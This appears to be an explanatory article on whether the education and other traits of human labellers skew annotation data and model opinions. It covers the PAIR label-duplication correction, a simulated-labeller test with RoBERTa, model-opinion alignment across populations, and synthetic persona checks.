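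These figures may not describe the people who rate answers for commercial models. Technology companies often recruit such workers from the Global South, according to *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025).

### Does education change the labels?

The measured effects of education are mostly small, and studies disagree about whether they are real. Pei and Jurgens compared people with different levels of education, holding age, gender and race constant:

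| Task | College degree, compared with high school | Graduate degree, compared with high school |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of comments (1 to 5) | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Politeness of emails (1 to 5) | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Accuracy on a reading test (0 to 1) | +0.03 | +0.06 |

The differences were statistically significant for politeness but not for offensiveness. People with graduate degrees also had significantly higher reading accuracy, in the statistical sense. Even for politeness, raising the share of graduates in the pool from 33% to 67% would lower the average rating by only about 0.05 points (0.34 × 0.14).

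The politeness result is also less certain than it looks. The analysis accounted for differences between emails but not between individual raters, each of whom rated about 50 emails. If more of the graduates happened to be harsh raters, this could look like an effect of education.

A much larger dataset has about 136,000 hate speech labels from about 8,000 people. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that people with a high school education flagged more hate speech than other labellers of the same posts, while people with a PhD flagged less. But *Who and What?* (2026) analysed the same dataset, along with Pei and Jurgens' data, and found that no single characteristic of the labellers had a stable effect. In the hate speech data, 11 of the 15 stable effects came from the language of the posts. One of the other four came from a combination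 of age and political views, with older and younger people disagreeing most if they also had strong political views.

The two results may be compatible, because Giorgi and colleagues compared groups on one trait at a time. They found that religious people flagged more hate speech and atheists flagged less, so the difference between education groups could partly reflect religion. Weighting on education would then help only to the extent that education predicts religion.

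Other recent studies also found little effect. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in labels for sexism to the tweets themselves. It found no significant difference between labellers with bachelor's and master's degrees, but that comparison leaves out people without a degree. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between possible actions in everyday situations, and their preferences were similar across all recorded demographic groups.

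Weighting on education also can't remove careless or unstable answers if they are equally common at every education level. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that education and other personal traits were almost useless for predicting which raters would give inconsistent answers.

### Correcting the pool by copying labels

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, who compared labelling to a web survey, later worked with other researchers on a correction. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, call it population-aligned instance replication, or PAIR. It copies labels from underrepresented groups until the mix of labels matches the population:

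1. Post-stratify the labellers, which gives each group a weight w.
2. Multiply every weight by the same constant K to get convenient numbers.
3. Add extra copies of each label, where the number of copies is round(K × w) − 1.

In the paper's example, type A labellers make up two thirds of the pool and type B one third, but each type makes up half of the population. K is 4/3.

| | Share of pool | Share of population | Weight | Weight × 4/3 | Extra copies |
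|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Type B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

A tweet with six labels from type A and three from type B therefore ends up with six of each.

Using a label twice has the same effect on training as giving it a weight of 2, so PAIR works in software that doesn't accept weights. The duplicates add no new opinions, and by Kish's formula the 12 labels have an effective sample size of 8, one fewer than the 9 labels people gave.

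Rounding can make the match inexact. The weights in the polling example are 0.5 and 1.75. With K = 2 they become 1 and 3.5, and rounding 3.5 up to 4 gives degree holders 27% of the labels instead of 30%. With K = 4 the weights are 2 and 7, which gives exactly 30% but makes the dataset four times as large.

### A test with simulated labellers

Eckman and colleagues started with 3,000 real tweets and used 12 people's labels for each to calculate p, the share who found it offensive. They then simulated new labellers. Type A calls a tweet offensive with probability p − β and type B with probability p + β, with both limited to the range from 0 to 1. The team varied the bias β from 5 to 30 percentage points and created four versions of the data:

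| Dataset | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often use to classify text, on 2,000 of the tweets and tested it on 500. They repeated the training five times and averaged the results. They measured calibration as the average gap between the model's predicted probability and p. They also calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flags.

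For offensive language, training on the skewed datasets worsened calibration, and more so as the bias increased. At every level of bias, the model trained on the corrected data was about as well calibrated as the one trained on representative data. F1 fell as the bias increased but was similar for all four datasets.

The size of the error in the simulation may explain why F1 barely differed. With a bias of 30 points, the skewed pool understates by 10 points the share of people who find a typical tweet offensive. A tweet that offends 70% of people appears to offend 60%, so the model should still flag it. Only tweets that offend between 50% and 60% of people fall below the 50% cut-off. The error matters more to a platform that uses the probabilities themselves, for example to estimate how much of its content users find offensive.

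PAIR did not clearly help with hate speech, which was much rarer, at 17% of labels. Models trained on the corrected and skewed data had similar calibration. For biases between 10 and 20 points, the model trained on representative data had the worst calibration. Eckman and colleagues suggest there were too few positive labels for the correction to make a clear difference.

The calibration measure may also have contributed. Suppose none of the original labellers considered a tweet hateful, so p is 0. With a bias of 20 points, type A never flags it and type B flags it 20% of the time, so the rate is 10% in the simulated population but only 6.7% in the skewed pool. The measure still uses 0% as the correct rate, so it favours the skewed data.

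This problem disappeared when the team repeated the test on tweets that 40% to 60% of the original labellers had flagged. For both tasks, the corrected data gave results similar to those from the representative data, and better calibration than the skewed data. These tests used only 267 tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech, so they are weaker evidence than the main test.

The test was also easier than a real correction would be. The labellers were simulated, the team knew the right population shares, and a labeller's type was the only reason for systematic disagreement. Weighting on type could therefore correct all of the bias, whereas real pools may also be skewed on traits nobody measured. The simulated types usually disagreed by 10 to 60 percentage points, while the politeness ratings of graduates and non-graduates differed by less than 4% of the scale, so real education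 weights would probably change a model much less.

Eckman and colleagues recommend first finding out which traits affect both people's willingness to label and the labels they give. Research teams then need to collect data on those traits from the labellers and find reliable population figures for them.

### Whose opinions do language models match?

Companies tune language models using people's ratings of the models' answers, so a skewed group of raters could affect the opinions the models express. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models agreed most with liberal, high-income and well-educated Americans, according to *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026).

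Newer models show a similar pattern in Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each question, the agreement between a person and a model is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

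On average, the models agreed more with people who had more education, higher incomes or white-collar jobs, and less with unemployed people. The differences were modest. Agreement was 0.039 higher among people who felt most comfortable about their household income than among those who felt least comfortable, or about a fifth of one step on a question with five options. By comparison, the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.090.

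Wightman and colleagues tested whether countries differed only because their populations did. They weighted the data so that every country had approximately the same mix of education, income and other traits, but the differences between countries hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029.

The education gap was also small for five slightly older models in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), and agreement didn't rise steadily with education. The models' average agreement with Americans' opinions was lowest for high school graduates (82.3) and highest for people with some college education (84.0), with postgraduates at 83.4. Calibrating the models improved the average for every education group but widened the range from 1.7 points to 2.4.

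None of these comparisons shows that the raters caused the pattern. Educated people may have written more of the text the models learned from, and developers also decide how a model should answer. Weighting the raters would correct only the part of the gap that the raters caused.

Reweighting raters also can't recover a preference for answers they were never offered, a problem that resembles a lack of overlap in a survey. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that many preferred answers reflecting traditional values, or values that emphasise economic and physical security. They then had 21 models write sets of four answers to everyday questions. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security.

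Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. Models trained on choices between these more varied answers were better at learning all the values tested.

### Can synthetic respondents fill the gaps?

Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents or labellers, giving each one a persona, a short profile of a fictional person. A developer can generate as many personas without a degree as needed, but must first decide which population the full set of personas should match.

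Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, checked one million Korean personas published by the chip company NVIDIA. They divided them into 204 groups by sex, age and province, and calculated

distance = ½ × Σ |share of personas − share of population|

This is the largest possible error in the share of any group formed by combining the 204. It was 1.81 percentage points compared with South Korea's resident register for April 2026, but 0.56 points compared with the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The register includes Koreans living abroad and the census does not. The population had also changed, and the register had shifted by 1.60 points in the 15 months to April 2026.

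The choice of reference data also changed which groups appeared underrepresented. The personas' share of people aged 70 or over was 1.13 points too low compared with the April register, but almost exactly matched the census. Raking to the register reduced the overall distance from 1.81 to 0.73 points, and post-stratifying on all 204 groups removed it. The personas include education, but Song and Hong did not check it because they lacked comparable official figures.

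Even personas in the right proportions may not answer as real people would. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found that the model DeepSeek-V3 was poor at simulating how Chinese people with low incomes or no college degree view capitalism. In the hate speech study, Giorgi and colleagues gave a small open model the traits of each human labeller. The strength and direction of the model's biases barely correlated with those of the people it imitated (−0.1).

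Synthetic answers can also follow a persona too closely. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), models answered questions using profiles of real European survey respondents. The profiles explained 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Weights change how much each persona counts but not how the model answers for it, and applying population weights barely changed the figures, to 18%, 69% and 73%.
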